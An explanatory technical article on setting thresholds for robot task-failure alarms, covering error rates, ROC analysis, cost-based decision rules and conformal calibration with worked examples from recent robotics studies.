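# Robot failure alarms: setting the threshold between missed failures and false alarms

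## How a robot failure alarm works and the two ways it can be wrong

A robot failure alarm is a program that monitors a robot during a task and warns when the robot is likely to fail. At short intervals, it computes a failure score, a number meant to rise when the task is going wrong. If the score rises above a set threshold, the alarm stops the robot or calls a person. The alarm can miss a failure, or it can give a false alarm when the robot would have finished the task. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but causes more false alarms.

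Recent work on these alarms mostly concerns robots that run a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's own joint readings and sometimes a written instruction into movements. A large policy that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for VLAs, put the VLAs' success rates at 80 to 90 percent on tasks they had trained on and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. Listing the possible failures in advance is not practical because their range is vast and provoking them on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. A task-failure alarm is not a certified safety stop. Industrial robot installations must have separate emergency and protective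 stops, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives their default performance levels.

### One attempt, step by step

An attempt (called a "rollout" in the research literature) is one execution of a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot arm that was instructed to put a mushroom on a plate. The policy receives the camera images and the instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. A small detector attached to the policy turns the policy's internal state into a failure score. The robot moves, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's simulated tests, a cycle lasted 0.4 seconds and the score took about a tenth of a millisecond to compute, so the score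 for each sequence of movements was ready before the robot carried them out.

In the mushroom demonstration, the gripper was on course to miss the mushroom. The score rose above the threshold, the policy paused, a correction moved the arm towards the mushroom, and the grasp succeeded. Without the alarm, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table.

If s_t is the score at step t and h is the threshold, the alarm sounds at the first step where s_t ≥ h. If no such step exists, the attempt ends without an alarm. The score need not be a probability. One version of the *SAFE* detector adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so after 100 steps the score can lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A threshold of 40 on that scale can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of recorded attempts. The threshold may also change during an attempt. Römer and colleagues observed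 that scores are often lowest at the start. *Foresight* (2026), which describes a detector for long manipulation tasks, uses a threshold that follows the average score of successful attempts plus a margin set by conformal calibration.

Some scores measure how unfamiliar the robot's current observations are. Others measure how inconsistent its planned actions are. For example, Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, compares the policy's latest plan with the one it made a moment earlier. A third kind of score comes from a classifier that takes the policy's internal features as input, as in *SAFE* and the mushroom demonstration.

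Designers separately choose what the robot does after the score crosses the threshold. It may abandon the attempt, hand control to a person, run a scripted recovery or start again. Whether any of these helps depends partly on when the alarm sounds relative to the failure onset, which is when the mistake that ruins the attempt becomes apparent. An alarm before the onset can prevent the failure, and a later one may still save time. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that drops a block from a loose grasp into a spot it can hardly reach. Left alone, the robot keeps trying for the block until time runs out, whereas a reset gets the task done sooner.

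### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An attempt either fails or succeeds, and the alarm either sounds or does not, which gives four outcomes. The numbers below come from a hypothetical laboratory test of 100 attempts, 50 failed and 50 successful. The detector catches 45 of the failures and flags 5 of the successes.

| | Attempt fails | Attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | Detected failure (true positive): 45 | False alarm (false positive): 5 |
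| **Alarm stays silent** | Missed failure (false negative): 5 | Correct silence (true negative): 45 |

The even split is realistic for a laboratory. For its real-robot test, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts on each of 13 tasks, and Agia tested on 10 successful and 10 failed attempts.

To fill in such a table, researchers need to know how every attempt would have ended without the alarm. They can find out by running the detector on recorded attempts, where it can't stop the robot. In live use this is harder to find out, because once an alarm has stopped the robot, nobody can observe whether it would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by restoring saved moments of an attempt and letting the robot continue from there.

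*MOON* (2026), a study of an agent that follows written route directions, provides a less tidy set of counts. Of 1,839 attempts, 1,173 would have succeeded and 666 would have failed. The detector raised 527 alarms, 152 of them on attempts that would have succeeded. The table gives the definitions of the basic rates and their values for both cases.

| Rate | Definition | Laboratory example | *MOON* |
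|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true positive rate, TPR) | Share of failed attempts that raise an alarm | 45/50 = 0.90 | 375/666 = 0.56 |
| Miss rate | Share of failed attempts that raise no alarm, or one minus the detection rate | 5/50 = 0.10 | 291/666 = 0.44 |
| False-alarm rate (false positive rate, FPR) | Share of successful attempts that raise an alarm | 5/50 = 0.10 | 152/1,173 = 0.13 |
| Failure rate (base rate, prevalence) | Share of all attempts that fail | 50/100 = 0.50 | 666/1,839 = 0.36 |
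| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of alarms raised on attempts that really fail | 45/50 = 0.90 | 375/527 = 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the detection rate and the share of successes left unflagged | (0.90 + 0.90)/2 = 0.90 | (0.56 + 0.87)/2 = 0.72 |

The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that the alarm interrupted, while precision is the share of all alarms that were right. In the laboratory example, a tenth of the successes raise an alarm and a tenth of the alarms are false, but these figures match only because the example uses round numbers and an even split between successes and failures. For the navigation agent, 13 percent of successes raised an alarm, while 29 percent of alarms were false. Precision also depends on how often the robot fails, so the laboratory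 figure of 0.90 does not carry over to a workplace where failures are rare.

When most attempts succeed, an alarm that never sounds has high ordinary accuracy, which is the share of all attempts that the detector classifies correctly. If 95 of 100 attempts succeed, that alarm is right 95 times. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, so the same alarm scores only 0.5, as does an alarm that always sounds.

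None of these rates measures when the alarm came. A warning one step before the time limit counts as a detection, just like a warning before the gripper slips. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also report an early detection rate, which counts only the failures flagged at or before the onset. In *MOON*, for example, the alarms came a median of 13 small movements after the agent had left its route.

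### One crossing flags the whole attempt

Most evaluations apply an any-step rule. Agia, for instance, counts a failure as detected if the detector gives a warning at any point in the attempt, and a success as correctly left alone only if it never gives one. With a constant threshold, this means comparing the threshold with the attempt's highest score. If a robot behaves normally for two minutes, produces one score above the threshold, and then finishes the task, the attempt still counts as a false alarm. In live use, the robot would have stopped at that score.

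A long attempt therefore has more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one. Suppose that at each step of a healthy attempt the score has one chance in a thousand of crossing the threshold by accident, independently of the other steps. Over n steps, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. At 0.4 seconds per step, a one-minute attempt has 150 steps and a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. A five-minute attempt has 750 steps and a 53 percent chance. The real increase is usually smaller because scores at neighbouring steps are similar, but a low error rate per step still does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate per attempt. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of robot failure detectors, considers the extreme case of a score that only counts the steps so far. This score raises an alarm on exactly those attempts that run for more steps than the threshold, whatever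 the robot is doing.

Designers have two common ways to keep a stray score from stopping the robot. One is to sound the alarm only when the score has stayed above the threshold for several frames, as the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does with three. The other is to combine the scores of the last several steps and apply the threshold to the result. Römer and colleagues found that judging each step by itself flagged most of the successful attempts, while combining recent steps greatly reduced the false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. Some delay is hard to avoid because older, low scores dilute the first high ones, and *MOON* partly attributes its late alarms to its averaging window.

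### Moving the threshold

In the laboratory test, the detector caught 45 failures and raised 5 false alarms. Its detection rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rate of 0.10 are the operating point for one threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector might catch 48 failures but flag 12 successes, which would reduce the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.04 and raise the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.24. With a threshold higher than the original, it might flag only 1 success but catch only 38 failures, for a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and a miss rate of 0.24. The detector computes the same scores in all three cases. As long as some successful attempts have higher peak scores than some failed ones, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

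The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all possible thresholds, from one so high that the alarm never sounds to one so low that it always does. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the detector in one number. Under the any-step rule with a constant threshold, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates failed attempts from successful ones.

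AUROC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is of little use for judging a particular alarm, because its average includes thresholds that nobody would use. For this reason, Podolinsky and colleagues cut the curve off at a false-alarm rate of 0.4. They considered a detector impractical to deploy if it interrupts more than 40 percent of successful attempts.

Römer and colleagues measured this trade-off with a detector that has two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty in the planned actions. They tried three ways of setting the thresholds: a constant value, a band around the average score of successful attempts, and a separate threshold for each time step. They also tried raising the alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds, and raising it when either did. The results here are averages over five tasks, in order of detection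 rate.

| Scores that must cross | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Both | Band | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Both | Separate for each step | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Either | Constant | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Either | Band | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Either | Separate for each step | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Each gain in detection comes with more false alarms. The last version misses essentially no failures, but it interrupts 95 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. The second and third versions have the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but one misses 28 percent of failures and interrupts 16 percent of successes, while the other misses 9 percent and interrupts 35 percent. Balanced accuracy can't be used to choose between them, because it gives a percentage point of missed failures the same weight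 as a percentage point of interrupted successes. Römer and colleagues suggest that the more sensitive "either" rule may be preferable where a failure could injure people or damage expensive items.

The "either" rule does not always add so many false alarms. Agia paired a check on the consistency of planned actions with a vision-language model that monitored the robot's progress on video, and stopped the attempt if either gave a warning. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check alone caught 8 of 10 failures and flagged 1 of 10 successes. The video model alone caught 9 failures and flagged no successes. Together they caught all 10 failures, with one false alarm. The pairing worked because the two detectors missed different failures and neither raised many false alarms on its own. With only ten attempts of each kind, one different outcome would have moved the detection rate or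 the false alarm rate by ten percentage points.

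## Setting the threshold from the costs of missed failures and needless stops

An operator who can estimate the loss from each kind of error can calculate where to set the threshold. Suppose a needless stop wastes 2 minutes, because someone has to walk over, check the robot and restart it, while a missed failure wastes 40 minutes on clearing up and redoing the work. Both losses must be in the same unit, which could also be money. Only their ratio affects the threshold, and here it is 20, because one missed failure wastes as much time as 20 needless stops.

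### When the score is a probability

Let p be the probability that the current attempt will fail, C_false the cost of a needless stop and C_miss the cost of a missed failure. If the alarm sounds, it is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Sounding the alarm is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

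which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Provost and Fawcett state the rule in the first form in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the second and credits the reasoning to Elkan. If both errors lose the same amount of time, the threshold is 50 percent. If a needless stop loses 2 minutes and a missed failure loses 40, the threshold is 2/42, or about 4.8 percent. At that probability of failure, 20 of every 21 stopped attempts would have succeeded, and those 20 needless stops lose 40 minutes, the same time saved by preventing the one failure.

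This calculation assumes that a caught failure causes no loss, but someone usually still has to deal with the robot. C_miss should therefore include only the loss that the alarm would have prevented. If a missed failure takes 40 minutes to put right and a caught one takes 10, C_miss is 30 minutes and the threshold rises to 2/32, or about 6.3 percent. The preventable loss can also change during an attempt. If the only loss is robot time, an alarm near the time limit saves almost none, so the threshold should rise as the attempt goes on.

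The formula works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 5 percent of the attempts with a p of 5 percent really fail. *To do or not to do* (2021), on cost-sensitive decisions, states this requirement and adds that scores that only rank cases are not enough. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) has an example from medical screening. A missed case is treated as twice as bad as a false positive, so the threshold is one third. One group of patients has a true risk of 40 percent, so the model should flag them. An overconfident model, which pushes probabilities too far towards 0 or 1, puts their risk at 23 percent and flags none of them, so the cost-based threshold brings no benefit.

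### When the score only ranks attempts

If the score is not a probability, the operator can still use costs, but has to apply them to the error rates that each threshold produces. Provost and Fawcett write the expected cost per attempt as

failure rate × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − failure rate) × false-alarm rate × C_false.

On a plot of the ROC curve, all operating points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is

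((1 − failure rate) / failure rate) × (C_false / C_miss).

Cost lines further towards the upper left represent lower costs, so the best threshold is at the point where the ROC curve touches the furthest line it can reach in that direction. The slope of the curve measures how much detection increases for each additional false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces costs as long as the curve is steeper than the cost line.

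Take 1,000 attempts, of which 20 fail, and a detector with two possible settings. The costs below include only misses and needless stops.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Missed failures (of 20) | 2 | 8 |
| Needless stops (in 980 successes) | 98 | 9.8 |
| Cost if a miss costs 40 minutes | 80 + 196 = 276 minutes | 320 + 19.6 ≈ 340 minutes |
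| Cost if a miss costs 20 minutes | 40 + 196 = 236 minutes | 160 + 19.6 ≈ 180 minutes |

A loses less time than B when a miss takes 40 minutes and a needless stop takes 2, but B loses less if a miss takes only 20 minutes. Going from B to A catches 6 more failures and adds 88.2 needless stops, so it saves time only if a miss takes longer than 88.2/6 = 14.7 needless stops. Comparing slopes gives the same result. From B to A, the detection rate rises by 0.30 and the false-alarm rate by 0.09, a slope of 3.33. This is steeper than the cost line for a 40-minute miss (49 × 2/40 = 2.45) but not for a 20-minute miss (4.9), so the extra alarms save time only in the first case.

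Both settings are far better than no alarm, which would lose 800 minutes at 40 minutes per miss. B is worthwhile unless a miss loses less than about 0.8 times as much time as a needless stop.

The failure rate matters as much as the costs. If 10 of the 1,000 attempts failed instead of 20, the switch would come at a ratio of 29.7, and B would lose less time overall even with 40-minute misses. Instead of using the geometry, an operator can add up the total cost of each candidate threshold on recorded attempts, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes. But if half of the recorded attempts are failures, as in many laboratory tests, the threshold with the lowest total will be too low for a robot that seldom fails. The operator has to take only the two error rates from the recordings and combine them with the failure rate at the workplace.

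The slope formula also gives the cost ratio implied by maximizing balanced accuracy, a popular measure. Balanced accuracy is highest at the threshold where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. At a failure rate of 2 percent, that threshold is the cheapest only if a miss costs 49 times as much as a needless stop. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), on non-destructive testing of structures, compares such general-purpose choices with a cost calculation. In its worked example, the cheapest threshold on a measured voltage differed from both the one with the highest balanced accuracy, a criterion engineers know as the Youden index, and the one at the point on the curve closest to perfect detection. A threshold that earlier researchers had recommended for the same kind of measurement would have had an expected cost of €1.9 million, 34 percent more than the optimum.

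### What belongs in each cost

A missed failure may damage the object, the robot or its surroundings. The loss is larger when nobody can undo the step, such as when a robot cuts a part too short. An unnoticed failure can cause a larger loss than a spectacular one. If a robot seals the wrong item in a box and moves on, later stations keep working on a faulty product, and nobody may notice the error until the product reaches the customer. Lost robot time is the easiest part of the loss to measure and often the smallest.

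A needless stop wastes robot time and the attention of whoever answers it. The intervention can also ruin an attempt that was going well.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured several of these quantities on a low-cost arm that moved a cube into a tray and back, logging the time, joint movement and human help for every attempt. A reset on request took a person 8.8 seconds, much less than the 48 seconds a failed attempt could last. But a reset is useful only if it makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and they found no sign of that. The arm placed the cube successfully in 8 of 13 attempts (62 percent) that directly followed a failed placement, compared with 60 percent overall. There was therefore little to gain from a rule that called a person after two failures in a row.

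In the sessions with that rule, each success took an average of 10.4 seconds of human time, against 2.3 seconds in the sessions without it. Only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds came from the rule's stops. Another 7.1 seconds went on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, mostly because of how few sessions there were: one repair alone took 130 seconds, and with five sessions in total, one such accident can dominate the average. An operator who attributed all that time to the alarm would have overestimated C_false many times over.

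A single average can also misrepresent C_miss. In the log, 11 of the 19 failed placements ended sooner than the typical successful one because the cube landed beside the tray, while 7 ran close to the 48-second limit. An alarm could have saved a useful amount of time only on the long ones.

### When an alarm saves only time

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked through the costs of an alarm that stops the robot, resets the scene and starts again. In their simulations, every failure was a robot that kept trying until time ran out. They set the price of a reset at 1 and priced robot time so that a typical successful attempt cost 0.1. The highest false-alarm rate at which the alarm still pays is then

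(failure rate / (1 − failure rate)) × detection rate × (saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm).

In one of their two main tests, 13.7 percent of attempts failed. The alarm, which measured how long the arm had gone without making progress, caught 88 percent of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each catch saved only the remaining 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets, because the scene needed a reset either way. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start over on a task it would have finished. So the ratio of C_miss to C_false was about 0.07, compared with 20 in the workplace example above.

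At these costs, acting on the alarm cost less than never intervening only if the false-alarm rate was below 1.01 percent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set the threshold to aim for 5 percent, and the rate on new attempts was 7.25 percent, so acting on the alarm cost more. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have had to keep its false-alarm rate below a limit of 2.0 to 3.3 percent, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came.

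They then chose the lowest-cost thresholds for eight combinations of detector and response. Five of these thresholds produced no alarms on new attempts, and the other three showed no clear saving. The cost rule can legitimately produce no alarms, because the robot should be left to finish if a reset has a high cost and a failure merely wastes time. However, the result depends on how often the robot fails and what its failures do. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed 34 percent of the time, one detector reduced costs slightly. The simulations also included no broken objects or damaged grippers, and a modest repair bill would raise C_miss well above 0.09 resets.

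### Interventions that spoil successful attempts

The navigation agent in *MOON* responds to an alarm by deleting its visual memory and handing control to a recovery policy. The researchers also ran every route without the alarm, so they could count how often the response changed the outcome. Of the 375 alarms on attempts that would have failed, 164 led to a success (44 percent). Of the 152 alarms on attempts that would have succeeded, 68 led to a failure (45 percent). On a second set of routes, the response turned 317 of 589 would-be failures into successes and 97 of 190 would-be successes into failures.

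These counts supply the losses for the probability rule, measured in successes. A needless alarm loses 0.45 successes on average, and silence on a failing attempt misses out on 0.44. The threshold is therefore 0.45/(0.45 + 0.44), or about 51 percent, so the agent should intervene only when it is more likely to fail than to succeed. The real alarms met that condition, since 71 percent of them fell on failing attempts, and they raised the success rate from 63.8 percent to 69.0. Only about 37 percent of random alarms fell on failing attempts, and they lowered the success rate to 60.4 percent.

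*MOON* also has results for several thresholds, and the success rate peaked in the middle of the range.

| False-alarm rate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 63.8% |
| 5.5% | 66.9% |
| 9.4% | 67.9% |
| 13.0% | 69.0% |
| 14.7% | 67.8% |

The researchers chose the best threshold on the same routes that they used for the final result, which tends to make the result look better than it is. When they repeated the selection, leaving out one building at a time, they chose the same threshold in 10 of 11 cases.

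A supervisor's interventions can similarly hurt a robot arm's performance. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising model monitored a robot policy and could take over. The policy failed 11 tasks under supervision that it completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of these cases, the supervisor's corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second try. The supervisor also told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn, which may have been a false alarm about a stall.

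The supervisor's rescue rate also depended on the kind of failure. It rescued 56 percent of attempts in which the policy had confused the order of steps or its own progress, but only 30 percent of those in which the policy had chosen the wrong object. On tasks that the policy had never completed alone, it rescued 20 percent (2 of 10). An alarm has little benefit if the available response cannot fix the failure, so a designer who can tell these kinds of failure apart should give them different thresholds.

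### The price of a person's attention

Human attention is harder to price than robot time, because the cost of an interruption depends on what the person was doing. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, express it as a risk of failure elsewhere. Their surgical robot moves soft tissue into a required shape and asks a human to take over when its predictions become uncertain. A needless request may distract a surgeon who is looking after another patient or robot. If q is the probability that such a distraction causes a failure elsewhere, the quantity to minimise is

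missed failures + q × false alarms.

Both harms are counted in failures. If the distraction from a needless request causes a failure with probability q, a missed failure does as much harm as 1/q needless requests. For example, if one distraction in 20 causes a failure, a miss is as harmful as 20 needless requests.

Thompson and colleagues tested their alarm in 40 trials on chicken and beef tissue, 21 of which would have failed without help. A threshold on position uncertainty missed 2 failures and raised 4 false alarms. When the robot also asked for help above a threshold on rotation uncertainty, misses fell to 1 and false alarms rose to 9. The second threshold therefore prevents one failure for every five extra needless requests, which is justified only if q is below 0.2. With the same error rates but a failure rate of 10 percent, q would have to be below about 0.02. Thompson and colleagues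 did not measure q, and they chose their thresholds from the error rates in 30 earlier trials. A surgical team could still use the formula to narrow the decision to whether q is low enough.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put a price on the next decision, after something has gone wrong. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. They take the cost of a correct repair as 1. A wrong repair adds 10, since someone has to undo it and the robot still needs the correct one. A question costs 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability a, acting has an expected cost of

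a × 1 + (1 − a) × 11 = 11 − 10a.

The person's answer is correct 80 percent of the time, useless 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. Asking therefore costs

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10a) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5a.

Acting and asking have the same expected cost when the probability that the robot is right, a, is 5/8.5, or about 0.59. Below that, the robot should ask. If the robot is right 40 percent of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80 percent, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8.

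This threshold depends strongly on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 1, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 0.82. At a penalty of 6 the threshold falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna assumed these penalties and varied them to see whether vision-language models would respond, but none of the six did. One model asked for help on every failure at every penalty, and another asked on 19 to 29 percent of failures, even when the penalty was low.

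The models' stated confidence was no substitute for measured accuracy. One model's stated confidence was 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another's was 100 even when its output was that nobody could determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend measuring the robot's accuracy on staged failures before it goes into service, and computing the threshold from the results.

The value of asking also depends on how directly people answer. The simulated answers at first named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the answers only hinted at the cause, as a bystander might, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Asking then helps much less, though the interruption still costs 3 units.

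### When the cost ratio is a guess

Few operators know what a missed failure costs them, and the studies above mostly assume their costs. A wrong guess adds less to the total cost when the cost curve is flatter near its lowest point. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate to the power of 0.1, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. It monitors 1,000 attempts, of which 20 fail. A needless stop costs 2 minutes and a missed failure costs 40. The table gives the best threshold for the true cost ratio of 20 and for guesses that are wrong by a factor of two.

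| Assumed cost ratio | Threshold on a calibrated probability | Resulting false-alarm rate | Resulting detection rate | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.013 | 0.65 | 307 minutes |
| 20 (correct) | 4.8% | 0.029 | 0.70 | 295 minutes |
| 40 | 2.4% | 0.062 | 0.76 | 316 minutes |

Doubling or halving the guessed cost ratio roughly doubles or halves the threshold and the number of needless stops. The total cost rises by only 4 to 7 percent, because the savings from fewer errors of one kind largely offset the cost of more errors of the other. Overestimating the ratio by a factor of four, however, raises the total cost by 38 percent. An error that large is easy to make because the rule uses the cost ratio together with the failure rate, so overestimating both by a factor of two produces a combined error of about four.

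When a detector has only a few settings, assuming the wrong ratio can also have a more abrupt effect. In the example with settings A and B, an operator who assumes a ratio of 10 when the truth is 20 chooses B and loses 340 minutes instead of 276, or 23 percent more. An operator who assumes 40 still chooses A and loses no extra time.

Provost and Fawcett suggest working with ranges for this reason. In one example, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, a miss costs $200 to $250, and there are five negative cases for every positive one. The slope of the cost line is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best across that range. For slopes from 0.5 to 3, three different classifiers are each best in part of the range, so better cost estimates would be worth the effort. An operator who believes that a miss costs as much as 20 to 60 needless stops can choose A over B without further study,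 because the whole range is above 14.7. A range of 10 to 30 would not settle the choice, because it includes values on both sides of 14.7.

Some of the robot studies pass this test easily. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the price of robot time tenfold, and in their main test acting on the alarm always cost more than never intervening. Telrandhe and Sharma tested a cost-based rule for calling a person on their recorded attempts, with weights on human time from 0.05 to 4. The rule never called for help at any weight, because the estimated benefit of a reset was negative at all ten decision points, and an intervention that doesn't improve the robot's chances isn't worth making whatever it costs.

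### When a fixed limit is the better rule

Some operators would do better to set a maximum for one error rate and minimise the other. Provost and Fawcett describe the version that limits false alarms, which statisticians call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The operator chooses the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep the false alarm rate within the limit. Conformal methods can set such a limit from recorded attempts.

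A limit on one error rate makes sense when the two errors have no common unit. A hospital may be unwilling to say how many minutes of a surgeon's time equal one injury, but able to agree on the largest share of failures the alarm may miss. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) makes the same argument for medical classification, where practitioners may find costs harder to choose and interpret than an upper bound on an error rate. A limit is also safer when nobody knows the failure rate, as with a newly installed robot, because the cost rule requires that rate, whereas an operator can check a false-alarm rate using only successful attempts.

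Staffing can also limit the choice of threshold. In the example, setting A raises 116 alarms per 1,000 attempts, 18 of them on real failures, and setting B raises about 22. If the people on duty can answer only 50, setting A is unworkable at any cost ratio, because some of its alarms would go unanswered and operators might stop responding to the rest. Provost and Fawcett treat this limit as a cap on the total number of alarms and set the threshold to catch as many failures as possible within it.

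Every limit still implies a judgment about how the cost of a missed failure compares with the cost of a needless stop. An operator with a 2 percent failure rate who caps false alarms at 1 percent, and so ends up with B, acts as if a missed failure cost less than 14.7 needless stops. If the operator believes a miss costs as much as 100 needless stops, the cap is too strict.

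## Conformal thresholds that limit false alarms

An operator who wants false alarms in at most, say, 10 percent of successful attempts can use split conformal prediction to set the threshold from the ranked scores of recorded successes. The method works for any distribution of scores and requires no recorded failures.

### From ranked successes to a threshold

The calculation has four steps.

1. Let the robot work under its normal conditions until it has completed n successful attempts that played no part in training the detector. These form the calibration set.
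2. Note the highest failure score of each attempt, its peak.
3. Choose α, the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Sort the n peaks from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold. The alarm sounds when a new score goes above it.

With 50 successful calibration attempts and a false-alarm limit of 10 percent, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest peak. Four of the calibration attempts had higher peaks.

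If the robot makes another attempt under the same conditions, and that attempt would succeed, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that nobody could tell from the scores which attempt came last. The alarm sounds only if the new peak is above the 46th calibration peak, in one of places 47 to 51. The chance of that is 5/51, or 9.8 percent. For any n, the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only reduce this chance, since a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm.

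The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new attempt. An operator who took 90 percent of 50 and used the 45th peak would get a false-alarm rate of 6/51, or 11.8 percent, which is over the limit.

The false-alarm limit applies to the whole attempt. Römer and colleagues prove this by noting that if the score is above the threshold at any step, its peak is too. The score has more chances to cross the threshold by accident in a long attempt, but the calibration peaks already reflect this because the calibration attempts had the same chances.

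The calibration attempts must be separate from the training attempts because a detector usually gives lower scores to attempts it was trained on. A threshold based on those scores would be too low for new attempts. Römer and colleagues nevertheless used the same successes for both purposes to save robot time. They found that this worked well in their experiments but acknowledged that the limit on false alarms no longer strictly holds.

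A small calibration set cannot support a strict limit. With 10 successes, the highest available threshold is the largest of their 10 peaks, and a new success has a 1/11 (9.1 percent) chance of exceeding it. A 5 percent limit would require the 11th of 10 values, so the only threshold guaranteed to meet it is infinite, and the alarm would never sound. A limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1 successes, which is 9 for a 10 percent limit, 19 for 5 percent and 99 for 1 percent.

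Tests on real robots are often near or below these minimums. Römer and colleagues had 10 calibration successes for each of their two real tasks and averaged their results over ten false-alarm limits, from 1 to 10 percent, but 10 successes can support only the 10 percent limit. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, aimed for a 10 percent limit with 8 successes, which can support no limit below 1/9, or about 11 percent.

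When a calibration set is only just large enough, a single odd success can set the threshold. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector for vision-language-action models with 20 successes and a 5 percent limit, so the formula selected the largest of the 20 peaks. One of their scores measures how unusual the policy's internal features are. On a task with blocks, its average precision over all possible thresholds was 0.83 with one policy and 0.73 with another, but at the calibrated threshold it caught only 7 and 3 percent of the failures. Seligmann and colleagues attribute such low detection rates to outliers in the calibration set.

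### The limit holds on average over calibration sets

The 9.8 percent in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have recorded, but the operator records only one set and keeps the resulting threshold. If those 50 successes happened to have low peaks, the threshold is too low, and the alarm will keep interrupting more than 10 percent of successes until someone recalibrates it.

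On average, 5 of 50 calibration attempts come from the tenth of all possible successes with the highest peaks. If 4 or fewer do, the 46th-lowest peak lies below that group, and the actual false-alarm rate is above 10 percent. If the attempts are independent, the binomial distribution puts the probability of this at 43 percent.

If the scores also have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. For 50 successes this is Beta(5, 46), with a mean of 9.8 percent and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. About nine calibrations in ten produce a rate between 4 and 17 percent. The table compares calibration sets of different sizes, all with a 10 percent limit.

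| Calibration successes | Peak used as threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation (points) | Chance that the rate is above 10% | Chance that it is above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 9.1% | 8.3 | 35% | 20% |
| 50 | 46th | 9.8% | 4.1 | 43% | 11% |
| 100 | 91st | 9.9% | 3.0 | 45% | 6% |
| 500 | 451st | 10.0% | 1.3 | 48% | under 0.1% |

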